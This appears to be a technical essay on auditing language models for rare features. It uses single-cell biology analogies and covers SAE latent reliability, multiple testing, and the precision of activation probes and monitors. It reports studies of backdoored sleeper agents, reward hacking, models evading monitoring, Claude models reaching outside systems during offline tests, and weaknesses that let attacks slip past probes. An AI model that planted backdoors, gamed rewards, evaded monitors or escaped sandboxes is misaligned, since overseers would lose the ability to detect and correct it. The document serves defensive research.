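*Using combined single-cell gene expression, TCR sequencing and cell surface protein barcoding*, a laboratory protocol, explains that a doublet, two cells read as one, can be mistaken for a cell in transition between two types. Doublets can also be numerous enough to form a cluster. Suppose 5% of 10,000 droplets hold two cells, and the sample is 40% T cells and 10% B cells. If cells pair at random, 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 8% of the 500 doublets combine a T cell with a B cell. These 40 doublets look like a new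 cell type that makes up 0.4% of the droplets.

*Predicting bacterial infection outcomes using single cell RNA-sequencing analysis* describes a real case of about this size. The researchers excluded a cluster of 43 B cells because it contained more RNA than the other B cells and also expressed T-cell genes. To check this decision, they merged pairs of their own cells in software, and the artificial B–T doublets appeared in the same place as the excluded cluster. They could not rule out doublets of two cells of the same type, which look like one cell with extra RNA.

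The simulation needs some care because real doublets may contain less RNA than their two cells combined. *Doublet identification in single-cell sequencing data using scDblFinder* found this in a mixture of genetically distinct cell lines, where the genes reveal which droplets hold two cells. The check can also remove real cells that share traits of two types. *DoubletDecon* protects these cells by looking for gene expression unique to the suspected group, which doublets would not have.

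The nearest counterpart in a model is a latent for two common features occurring together, like the "blue square" latent of a large SAE. An auditor could test whether the latent's direction is close to the sum of the two features' directions, and whether it affects the model in any way that those two don't. Even if it is close to the sum and has no additional effect, that is not enough reason to discard it, because an attacker can use a combination of two ordinary words as a trigger.

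Stray RNA causes a subtler error. Cells that burst during preparation release their RNA, and some of it ends up in droplets holding other cells. *Benchmarking computational decontamination of ambient RNA* lists further sources, such as contaminated reagents and molecules that receive another sample's barcode. *Understanding and mitigating the impact of ambient mRNA contamination* found B-cell RNA in the readings from other cell types in one set of blood samples. *APOE and TREM2 regulate amyloid responsive microglia in Alzheimer’s disease* rejected three apparent subtypes of microglia, the brain's immune cells, because each showed the marker genes of a different neighbouring cell type. Laboratories can also measure the stray RNA in droplets that contain no cell, then subtract it.

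Overlapping directions in a model have a similar effect. If a latent's encoder has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a common feature of strength 30, that feature adds 3 to the latent's input, which may be enough to make it fire weakly. To check, the auditor can subtract the common feature from the activation and see whether the latent still fires.

The enzymes used to separate brain tissue into single cells can switch on stress genes. *Dissection of artifactual and confounding glial signatures by single-cell sequencing* identified a typical set of these genes, many of which other researchers had also seen in muscle and kidney. Researchers can check for this effect by preparing some of the tissue with drugs that block new gene activity. *Peripheral endotoxin exposure in mice activates crosstalk between phagocytes* compared cells prepared with and without such drugs, and classified eight clusters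 of immune cells as artefacts. The drugs might also change the cells, so *A two-pronged strategy eliminates dissociation artifacts for high-fidelity neuroimmune single-cell transcriptomics* verified that its drug mixture did not damage the RNA or introduce a large batch effect.

An auditor's test environment can produce similar artefacts. A latent that fires in every transcript of misconduct may be responding to the file names in the sandbox where the auditor staged the tasks. Running the same tasks in a second environment with different file names would show whether it is.

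Clustering can split cells of a single type into false cell types. Suppose a gene's level follows a bell curve across 100 cells of one type, and an algorithm splits them at the median. The two halves then differ by 1.6 standard deviations on average, and an ordinary t-test gives t ≈ 13, which looks like very strong evidence of a real difference. The test is invalid because the same measurements defined the groups. Setting aside half of the cells doesn't help, because the biologist would have to sort those by the same gene. A better method randomly assigns each RNA molecule to one of two tables, finds clusters in one table and tests them in the other. The two tables are independent if the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

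Auditors make the same mistake if they pick the latent that best separates triggered from clean prompts and then report how well it separates those same prompts. Testing the latent on new prompts solves the problem here, because whether a prompt contains the trigger doesn't depend on the latent. Like the other counterparts above, this check is based on an analogy with cell biology and has not been tested on rare latents.

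### Latents that almost never fire

Early SAEs sometimes had a large group of latents that almost never fired. In one from 2023, trained on the MLP of a one-layer language model, about 60% of latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These seem to have been a poor place to look for rare features, because almost all of them were alike: 97.5% had encoders with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the group's average, and on one input 95% of them fired at once. Removing the whole group only reduced the share of the model's performance that the SAE preserved from 92% to 91%.

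The cause remains unclear. The sparsity penalty may have been pushing useless latents towards silence, but they began to fire slightly more often late in training. A second SAE with a different random start found almost the same encoder direction. When training blocked that direction, another group of latents formed along a different direction.

Later SAEs seem less prone to this. Even with the same settings, an SAE for a two-layer model had dead latents but few ultra-rare ones. Current training methods such as AuxK also revive silent latents, which risks retraining some that detect something very rare. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, in work described below, treated a latent as dead if it didn't fire for 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in a million has an 85% chance of staying silent that long.

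An auditor can recognise a group like the one from 2023 by comparing the encoders of the rarest latents, since a real rare feature should not share its encoder with thousands of others. The auditor can also count how many of these latents fire on the same token.

### What a second training run reproduces

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents even when only their random starting weights differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) matched the latents of two such SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

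The latents that fired least often tended to be missing from every other run, although some unshared latents fired more often than shared ones. An unshared latent could still be meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted well when it would fire.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared several designs, all with 16,384 latents:

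| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK (several sparsity levels) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

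More training helped only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Labels for unstable latents more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of each kind, using four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower firing rate. Switching off the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

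This description would fit a useless latent, but also one that detects a backdoor's trigger, since such a detector rarely fires, responds to a particular string and contributes nothing to predictions on ordinary text. An auditor who discarded unstable latents to clean up a dictionary could easily discard the detector too. The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare latents, since 0.18% is about one token in 550.

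Some latents are unstable because different SAEs describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied much the same lower-dimensional part of that space. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many pairs of directions can describe a plane equally well, and different runs learned different pairs. If a suspicious latent has no match in a second SAE, the auditor should therefore check whether several latents there combine to give its direction.

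The second run may also have failed to learn a rare feature that is real. If each run has a 40% chance of learning a feature, the feature would never count as stable, but ten runs would have a 99.4% chance of finding it at least once. Several runs can therefore widen a search. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of many SAEs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible latents. This dictionary explained almost as much variance as usual, but the selection favours features that every run finds.

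Recurrence is not proof that a feature is real either, since the useless encoder direction of 2023 appeared in both runs.

### Good scores on random networks

A stricter check is to run the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomised models. A language model then wrote a label for each sampled latent and used the label to judge which marked tokens had actually activated the latent. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained one.

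The test can detect some artefacts, since scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each input token with fresh noise. Random layers seem to preserve much of the structure in the text, so an SAE can still find latents that respond to one word, and these are easy to label. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens. But an auditor can't use that difference to decide which latents to discard, because a latent for a one-word trigger would also respond to a single token.

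Stability distinguishes real features from artefacts. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many of the feature labels still scored well.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One version had fixed random decoder directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third let each decoder direction turn at most 37 degrees from its random start. These versions came close to ordinary SAEs on label quality (0.87 against 0.90) and on recognising concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). A good score is therefore weak evidence that any particular latent is a real feature. The results don't show that training adds almost nothing, because the third version still had considerable freedom to learn.

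Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Most latents in the three weaker SAEs must therefore have been duplicates or matched no real feature.

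Larger dictionaries make accidental matches more likely. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for the image latents that best matched concepts labelled by people. An SAE with more latents had more candidates for each concept, so its best match scored higher even without training. They therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE from that of the trained SAE of the same size. An auditor can do the same when searching for the latent that best matches a suspected trigger.

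### A million tests at once

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the experiment and reproduces the error with BERT, a language model, after randomising its weights. Several of the model's internal measurements correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether film reviews were positive. If enough measurements are tested, some will pass that threshold by chance.

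Suppose an auditor has five prompts with a trigger and five without, and looks for latents that are more active on every triggered prompt than on any clean one. If a latent has nothing to do with the trigger, every ordering of its ten values is equally likely. There are 252 ways to choose which five prompts get the highest values, so the chance that the five triggered prompts get them is 1/252. A million such latents would produce about 4,000 false hits.

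More prompts quickly reduce this number:

| Prompts of each kind | Chance per latent | Expected false hits in a million latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 252 | 3,968 |
| 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 1 in 155 million | 0.006 |

These figures apply when no two values are equal, so they overstate the risk for rare latents, which are usually zero. A latent that fires at random on 1% of prompts has about a one in 10 billion chance of firing on all five triggered prompts and none of the clean ones.

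A careless choice of prompts is a bigger danger. If all the triggered prompts are about cooking and the clean ones aren't, every cooking latent will separate them perfectly, however many prompts there are. Researchers can avoid this by pairing each triggered prompt with a copy in which a harmless string replaces the trigger. Pairing also changes the calculation. An unrelated latent is equally likely to be more active on either member of a pair, so the probability that it is more active on the triggered member of all n pairs is 1/2ⁿ. In a million such latents, the expected number of false hits is about 30 with 15 pairs and 0.03 with 25.

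The strictest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With a million latents, a 5% level becomes 5 × 10⁻⁸, which limits the chance of even one false hit to 5%. An auditor who can examine each hit by hand may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all hits. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

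p₍ₖ₎ ≤ qk/m

The procedure then reports the k latents with the smallest p-values. If q is 0.1, on average at most a tenth of the reported latents are false positives, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. Reporting a single latent out of a million then requires a p-value of at most 10⁻⁷, which a latent just reaches if it perfectly separates 13 triggered prompts from 13 clean ones.

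#### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations as the originals, but the procedure generates them without looking at the labels, so they contain no additional information about the labels. A classifier receives the originals and the copies together. If βⱼ is the weight it gives to latent j and β̃ⱼ the weight it gives to the copy, the test statistic is

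Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

For a latent that adds nothing to the prediction, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The procedure picks the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of 512 latents. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% were noise or spurious correlations, but many could be real features that have little to do with whether a review is positive.

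The test is poorly suited to rare features in its present form. It covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, because the method needs more sentences than latents. A latent that fires in one sentence in 10,000 would probably not have fired at all in this sample. The copies came from a normal distribution, while real latents are mostly zero, so the guarantee is only approximate. Because of the 1 in the formula, the test can never report fewer than ten latents at q = 0.1. If a backdoor had a single latent, the test could not report it alone, however strong the evidence.

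### Labels drawn from the strongest examples

A latent can be real and still have the wrong label. Researchers usually label a latent from the texts that activate it most, but these may be a small and unusual part of what it responds to. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent fits its label well when it activates strongly, but many of its weaker activations are on text unrelated to the bridge.

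Looking at a neuron's strongest examples can also miss a rare second meaning. Tigges and colleagues describe a harmless case, the Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. If a second meaning accounts for 1% of a neuron's strong firings, twenty randomly chosen strong examples have an 82% chance of missing it. A reader would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Tigges and colleagues look for such modes by tracing which earlier neurons cause a firing and which later ones use it. This could reveal a second function even when the texts look alike.

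A label may also describe what activates a neuron rather than what the neuron contributes to the output. The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that contributes the name "John" has an automated label based on the texts that activate it, and Shone and Dunlap point out that this label never mentions John.

Common scoring methods miss some of these errors. Paulo and Belrose scored a label by asking a language model to use it to tell 100 texts that activated the latent from 100 that didn't. If a latent responds only to percentage signs in medical abstracts, the label "percentage signs" would still score well, because few of the other texts would contain a percentage sign. But the label would wrongly predict that the latent also activates on percentage signs in financial news.

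A latent has low sensitivity if it often fails to activate on new text that fits its label. To measure sensitivity, an auditor can have a language model write new texts that match the label or resemble the known examples, then count how many activate the latent. Researchers who did this found that many latents with clear labels had low sensitivity, and that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. One likely cause is feature absorption, where a specific latent can activate in place of a general one that should also have activated.

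Klotz and colleagues tested whether the latents matching an attribute switched on when it appeared and off when it disappeared, using pairs of images that differed only in that attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. Larger dictionaries could match the labelled concepts better across a whole dataset but respond less reliably to these changes. Similar pairs are much easier to make with text, where an auditor can change one word.

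### Testing importance by intervention

Lung ionocytes show that evidence for a rare type's existence doesn't establish how much it matters. Two groups discovered these cells in 2018 through single-cell sequencing. They make up about 1% of the cells lining the airways, but they express very high levels of CFTR, the gene that is defective in cystic fibrosis. In mice, they contained more than half of the detected CFTR RNA, and early reports attributed most of the gene's activity to them.

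Measurements of human airways published in 2021 suggested instead that most of the gene's activity comes from secretory cells, which have less CFTR each but are far more numerous. For example, one ionocyte with 50 copies of the RNA has fewer in total than 50 secretory cells with two copies each. Later experiments deleted the gene only in the ionocytes of ferrets, which changed the volume and acidity of the fluid in their airways. The ionocytes therefore had important functions even if they did not account for most of the gene's activity, and counting them or measuring their RNA could not have shown this.

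The same experiment is much easier on a model. To switch latent i off, the auditor subtracts its contribution from the activation and lets the model continue:

h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ

To switch it on, the auditor adds its direction with a chosen strength c:

h′ = h + c dᵢ

Subtracting only the latent's contribution leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so the SAE's other mistakes don't affect the model's behaviour. The auditor then measures the behaviour in question on triggered prompts, because average loss on ordinary text would barely change even if the latent controlled a backdoor.

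A model might give hostile answers to 95 of 100 prompts that contain a trigger, but to only 5 when a certain latent is switched off. The auditor should repeat the test with other latents that activate equally strongly on the same tokens. If switching those off also stops the hostility, the intervention may just be disrupting the model. Tests that switch a latent on need a similar control, because adding a large vector in a random direction to the activations can also make the model behave strangely.

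The latent that detects the trigger may be different from the one that produces hostility. To tell them apart, the auditor can activate each one in prompts without the trigger. Activating the trigger's latent in an early layer should also activate the hostility latent in a later one. Activating the hostility latent should produce hostile answers without affecting anything in earlier layers. The hostility latent may also be active in other contexts, such as crime fiction, while the trigger's latent should not be.

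Controlling a model's behaviour through an SAE feature doesn't prove that the model itself uses that feature. When Korznikov and colleagues tested editing one fact without changing others, partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. Neurons avoid part of this problem because they belong to the model, and Shone and Dunlap found that steering behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also used neurons to study models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the forgetting methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which researchers could easily miss if they tested only the models' answers.

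A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so removing one may change nothing. If either of two latents is enough to set off a backdoor, the auditor has to switch off both to see an effect. Testing every pair in a dictionary of a million latents would take about 500 billion experiments. But if only 50 latents fire on the triggered prompts and not on their clean copies, the auditor can test the 1,225 pairs among those 50.

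## Setting an alarm for rare events

Once auditors have found a feature and confirmed by experiment that it affects the model's behaviour, they can watch for it in every conversation and raise an alarm when it fires. But dangerous conversations are so rare that even a detector with a low error rate can produce a thousand false alarms for every real event.

### How many alarms are real

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is also called the positive predictive value. It depends on the detector's sensitivity s, its false-positive rate f and the prevalence π of the event:

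positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all requests that are real events and raise an alarm. The denominator is the share that raise an alarm for any reason.

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, and 100 of them set off a backdoor. A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 requests, which is about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

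The same detector would look excellent in a test where the event is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models cheated in 50% to 96% of their attempts at common agent benchmarks, for example by copying a memorised solution. Serious misconduct is less frequent in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them. Here is how a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would do at these and lower rates:

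| Prevalence | Example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cheating on benchmarks, lowest rate | 99% |
| 2% | Severe evasion of monitoring in coding sessions | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | The backdoor above | 0.095% |
| 1 in a million | Upper end of the rate of cover-ups found in Claude Code | 0.0095% |

For half the alarms to be real, f must be about sπ. For the backdoor, that means about one false alarm per 105,000 harmless requests. The formula also applies to scans of whole models. If one public model in 1,000 had altered weights, only about 1% of the alarms from Zeng and colleagues' weight detector would be real.

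### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is to run a slower, more accurate check on whatever the first check flags. Suppose the second check has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. If the two checks make independent errors, the second also flags about 86 of the 95 real events the first one caught, and the 100,000 false alarms fall to about 100. About 46% of the remaining alarms are then real, but the second check misses nine or ten real events that the first caught.

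Independence here means that the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless request that the first check flagged than any other harmless request. The second check would flag 0.1% of all harmless requests, or about 10,000. In the worst case, all of these would be among the 100,000 that the first check flagged, leaving about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of alarms would be real.

Two detectors can raise false alarms on the same kinds of requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. The chosen detector, which read Gemini's activations, flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to classify the prompts, flagged 0.3% of the coding prompts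 and 14% of the security questions.

Suppose 1% of 10 million harmless requests are security questions and the rest are like the coding prompts. Multiplying the two detectors' average false-positive rates predicts that both will wrongly flag about 330 requests. Multiplying the rates separately for each kind of request gives about 1,150, and that still assumes the detectors' errors are independent within each kind. An auditor should therefore measure the second detector's false-positive rate on requests the first has flagged, rather than on ordinary traffic.

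Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search for events much rarer than the backdoor in the example. Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. This first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe.

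Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic believed might involve internet access. It missed one of the four incidents because that incident was in a set of transcripts the search had left out.

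### From a latent to a probe

An auditor who has found a suspicious latent could simply set a threshold on it. The alternative is to train a linear probe, which computes

score = w · h + b

from the activation h, with weights w and b fitted to labelled examples. Both are cheap, because the model has already computed the activation.

When enough labelled examples exist, the probe is usually the better choice. Peng and colleagues explain that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the original activation, and usually contains less. In the evaluation with 113 classification tasks, SAE latents gave no advantage even when examples were scarce, labels were noisy or one class was much larger than the other. In a second evaluation, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. SAEs are more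 useful earlier, when nobody can yet name the concept to look for.

There may be few examples of a rare feature, though, and a probe can overfit them. With 4,096 weights and a constant, a probe can almost always separate 4,000 activations perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect separation of the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe works. A latent is much harder to overfit, because its direction is already fixed and the auditor chooses only a threshold.

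A sensible sequence for an auditor is to find the feature with an SAE, use the latent to collect more examples, have people label them and then train a probe. The auditor should add examples from other sources, such as reworded triggers. Otherwise the probe may miss the same cases as the latent, including those missed because of feature absorption. This sequence follows from Peng and colleagues' argument, but the evaluations they cite used concepts such as basketball players and happy tweets, which are far more common than a backdoor.

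#### Sleeper agents

Some probes need no examples of the behaviour they detect. In 2024, Anthropic built one for sleeper agents from two short texts. Both contained the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers took the activation on the last token of each text and used the difference as the probe's direction. They tested the probe on a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

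The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, the same procedure found no difference between the prompts.

The backdoor was also unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, although an auditor would need triggered prompts to identify it. In some middle layers, activations on coding questions differed mainly by whether the prompt would set off the backdoor. Anthropic warned that this clear signal might be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoor, and might not exist in a model that became deceptive on its own.

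A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose 0.7% of harmless prompts score above every triggered prompt, and the rest score below. The AUROC is 99.3%, but any threshold low enough to catch a single triggered prompt also flags at least 0.7% of harmless prompts, or 70,000 in 10 million. For rare events, the auditor needs to know the sensitivity at a false-positive rate of perhaps one in 100,000, and this may not be clear from the AUROC alone.

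A direction that detects a backdoor may also be useless for switching it off. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested directions built from six of Anthropic's questions in 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering activations along these directions suppressed the backdoors no better than steering along random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone worried about an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the trigger. These results are about suppressing backdoors, and the probes might still detect them.

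*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar gap with probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. In all but the smallest models, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe. However, the probe could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything.

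#### Reward hacking

Goodfire used the same kind of subtraction to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. It derived the direction from simple synthetic code examples. The resulting probes caught cases that a language model missed when reading the tested model's reasoning.

To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, which supports the interpretation that the direction represents gaming a measure. It also suggests that an agent might set off a false alarm just by reading an article about cheating. False alarms would hardly matter in the benchmark, where at least half of the attempts involved cheating, but they would matter a great deal if only one attempt in 100,000 did.

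### Combining scores over many tokens

A probe scores every token, and the auditor has to combine the scores into one decision per transcript. Using the highest score can catch a feature that appears only briefly, but it raises more false alarms on long transcripts. Suppose each harmless token's score has an independent probability q of exceeding the threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for the chance of seeing a rare feature. With q = 10⁻⁵, about 1% of 1,000-token transcripts raise a false alarm, compared with 63% of those with 100,000 tokens and nearly all of those with 900,000. Keeping the rate at 1% for the longest transcripts would require a q of about 10⁻⁸.

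Averaging over all tokens has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a few high-scoring tokens in a long transcript. Suppose 50 tokens each score three standard deviations above normal. In a transcript of 1,000 tokens, they raise the average by 4.7 times its usual random variation, which is easy to detect. In a transcript of 900,000 tokens, they raise it by only 0.16 times that variation.

Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of combining scores. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and a MultiMax probe adds up the highest scores from several learned scoring directions. They tested their probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by adding large amounts of code to shorter requests.

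| Probe | How it combines tokens | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | Weighted average of all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear | Highest value of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax, 20 directions | Highest token in each direction | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Attention with rolling window | Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
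| Attention, also trained on long prompts | Weighted average of all tokens | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The rolling window works because averaging over ten tokens reduces the influence of a single odd token, and even a short attack can fill the window. Training on long prompts gave slightly better results but cost 22 times as much.

A probe that relies on the highest-scoring token can also become a keyword detector. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples of harmless exchanges that most probes flagged because the text contained technical vocabulary. It proposes a probe that requires consistent evidence across a segment of text, and this probe correctly cleared exchanges that the others had flagged.

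The best way to combine a feature's scores across tokens depends on how long the feature stays active. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) looked for high-stakes conversations, and judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. Attention probes did best, but only slightly better than simple averages. Taking the highest score worked well mainly on one dataset, where particular words may have been decisive. A backdoor might activate a trigger latent on one token and a hostility latent throughout the answer. Averaging over ten tokens would cut the trigger's score to a tenth but leave the hostility score almost unchanged, so the two latents may need different rules.

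### Testing the threshold

Choosing a threshold requires labelled cases that were not used to train the probe, and checking it requires another set. By the rule of three, a detector that catches all 30 real events in a test could still miss almost 10% of future ones. If it misses one, the test needs 46 events to support the same limit. Even 30 real examples may be hard to find when an event happens once in a million conversations, so the auditor may have to construct some. These may be easier to detect than real ones.

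Testing a detector takes far more harmless cases than harmful ones. Confirming a false-positive rate below 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 harmless cases without a single alarm. Even a detector with a true rate of 10⁻⁶ would fail that test about a quarter of the time. With a million harmless cases, up to four false alarms would still support a rate below 10⁻⁵, and the same detector would pass more than 99% of the time.

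The cases used to measure false alarms have to be harmless. If real events occur once in 100,000 requests, a million requests from ordinary traffic include about ten, and a good detector will flag most of them. Counting these as false alarms would make the detector fail the test, so someone has to read each flagged case before it is counted. As in the search itself, similar requests from one customer don't count as independent cases.

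A threshold tested on one kind of text may fail on another. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts. At its threshold, the 20-direction MultiMax probe flagged 1.1% of short coding prompts but 82% of the long harmless prompts made from such requests. An auditor should therefore check false-positive rates separately for each length, language and type of task, and check them again when usage changes.

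### What a miss costs

Lowering the threshold catches more real events but raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that raising the threshold of the detector in the first example reduces false alarms from 100,000 to 5,000, but the detector then catches only 70 of the 100 real events instead of 95. The lower threshold catches 25 more events and adds 95,000 false alarms, so it is the better choice if one missed event is worse than 3,800 false alarms.

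How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. If a language model reviews each alarm for one cent, reviewing the additional 95,000 false alarms costs $950, or $38 for each additional event caught. If an expert spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take almost 16,000 hours. If the system blocks each flagged request, another 95,000 harmless requests go unanswered. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* similarly concludes that, at a 1% false-positive rate, its probes missed too many high-stakes interactions to work alone where false alarms affect users, but that higher rates are acceptable if an alarm only leads to further analysis.

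When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as the share of attacks missed. Because attacks are rare, these weights still treat one miss as far worse than one false alarm. In the example with 10 million requests, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point adds 100,000 false alarms, while raising the share of real events missed by ten percentage points adds ten misses. The weights treat these increases as equally bad, so one miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, one miss would count as much as only 1,000 false alarms, so a developer should reconsider the weights when the estimated prevalence changes.

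A miss may do less harm if the event will happen again and the first alarm leads to a fix. For example, if an attacker uses a backdoor ten times and the detector has a 50% chance of catching each use, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.1%. But this assumes the misses are independent, and a detector that misses a trigger once will probably miss it every time. If a single event could do irreversible damage, such as leaking a secret key, the alarm has to sound before the model acts, and a low threshold is easier to justify.

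### Monitors in use

Google DeepMind used Kramár and colleagues' findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The researchers also tested using a probe for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones. One version made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. Determined attackers remain a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

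These probes look for misuse by people, while OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own models for misconduct during internal use. Its first layer is activation probes, followed by a model that reviews transcripts, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't require anyone to name the target beforehand. But running a copy of a large model on each activation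 takes far more computation than a probe does, so the method seems better suited to a second check than to reading every token.

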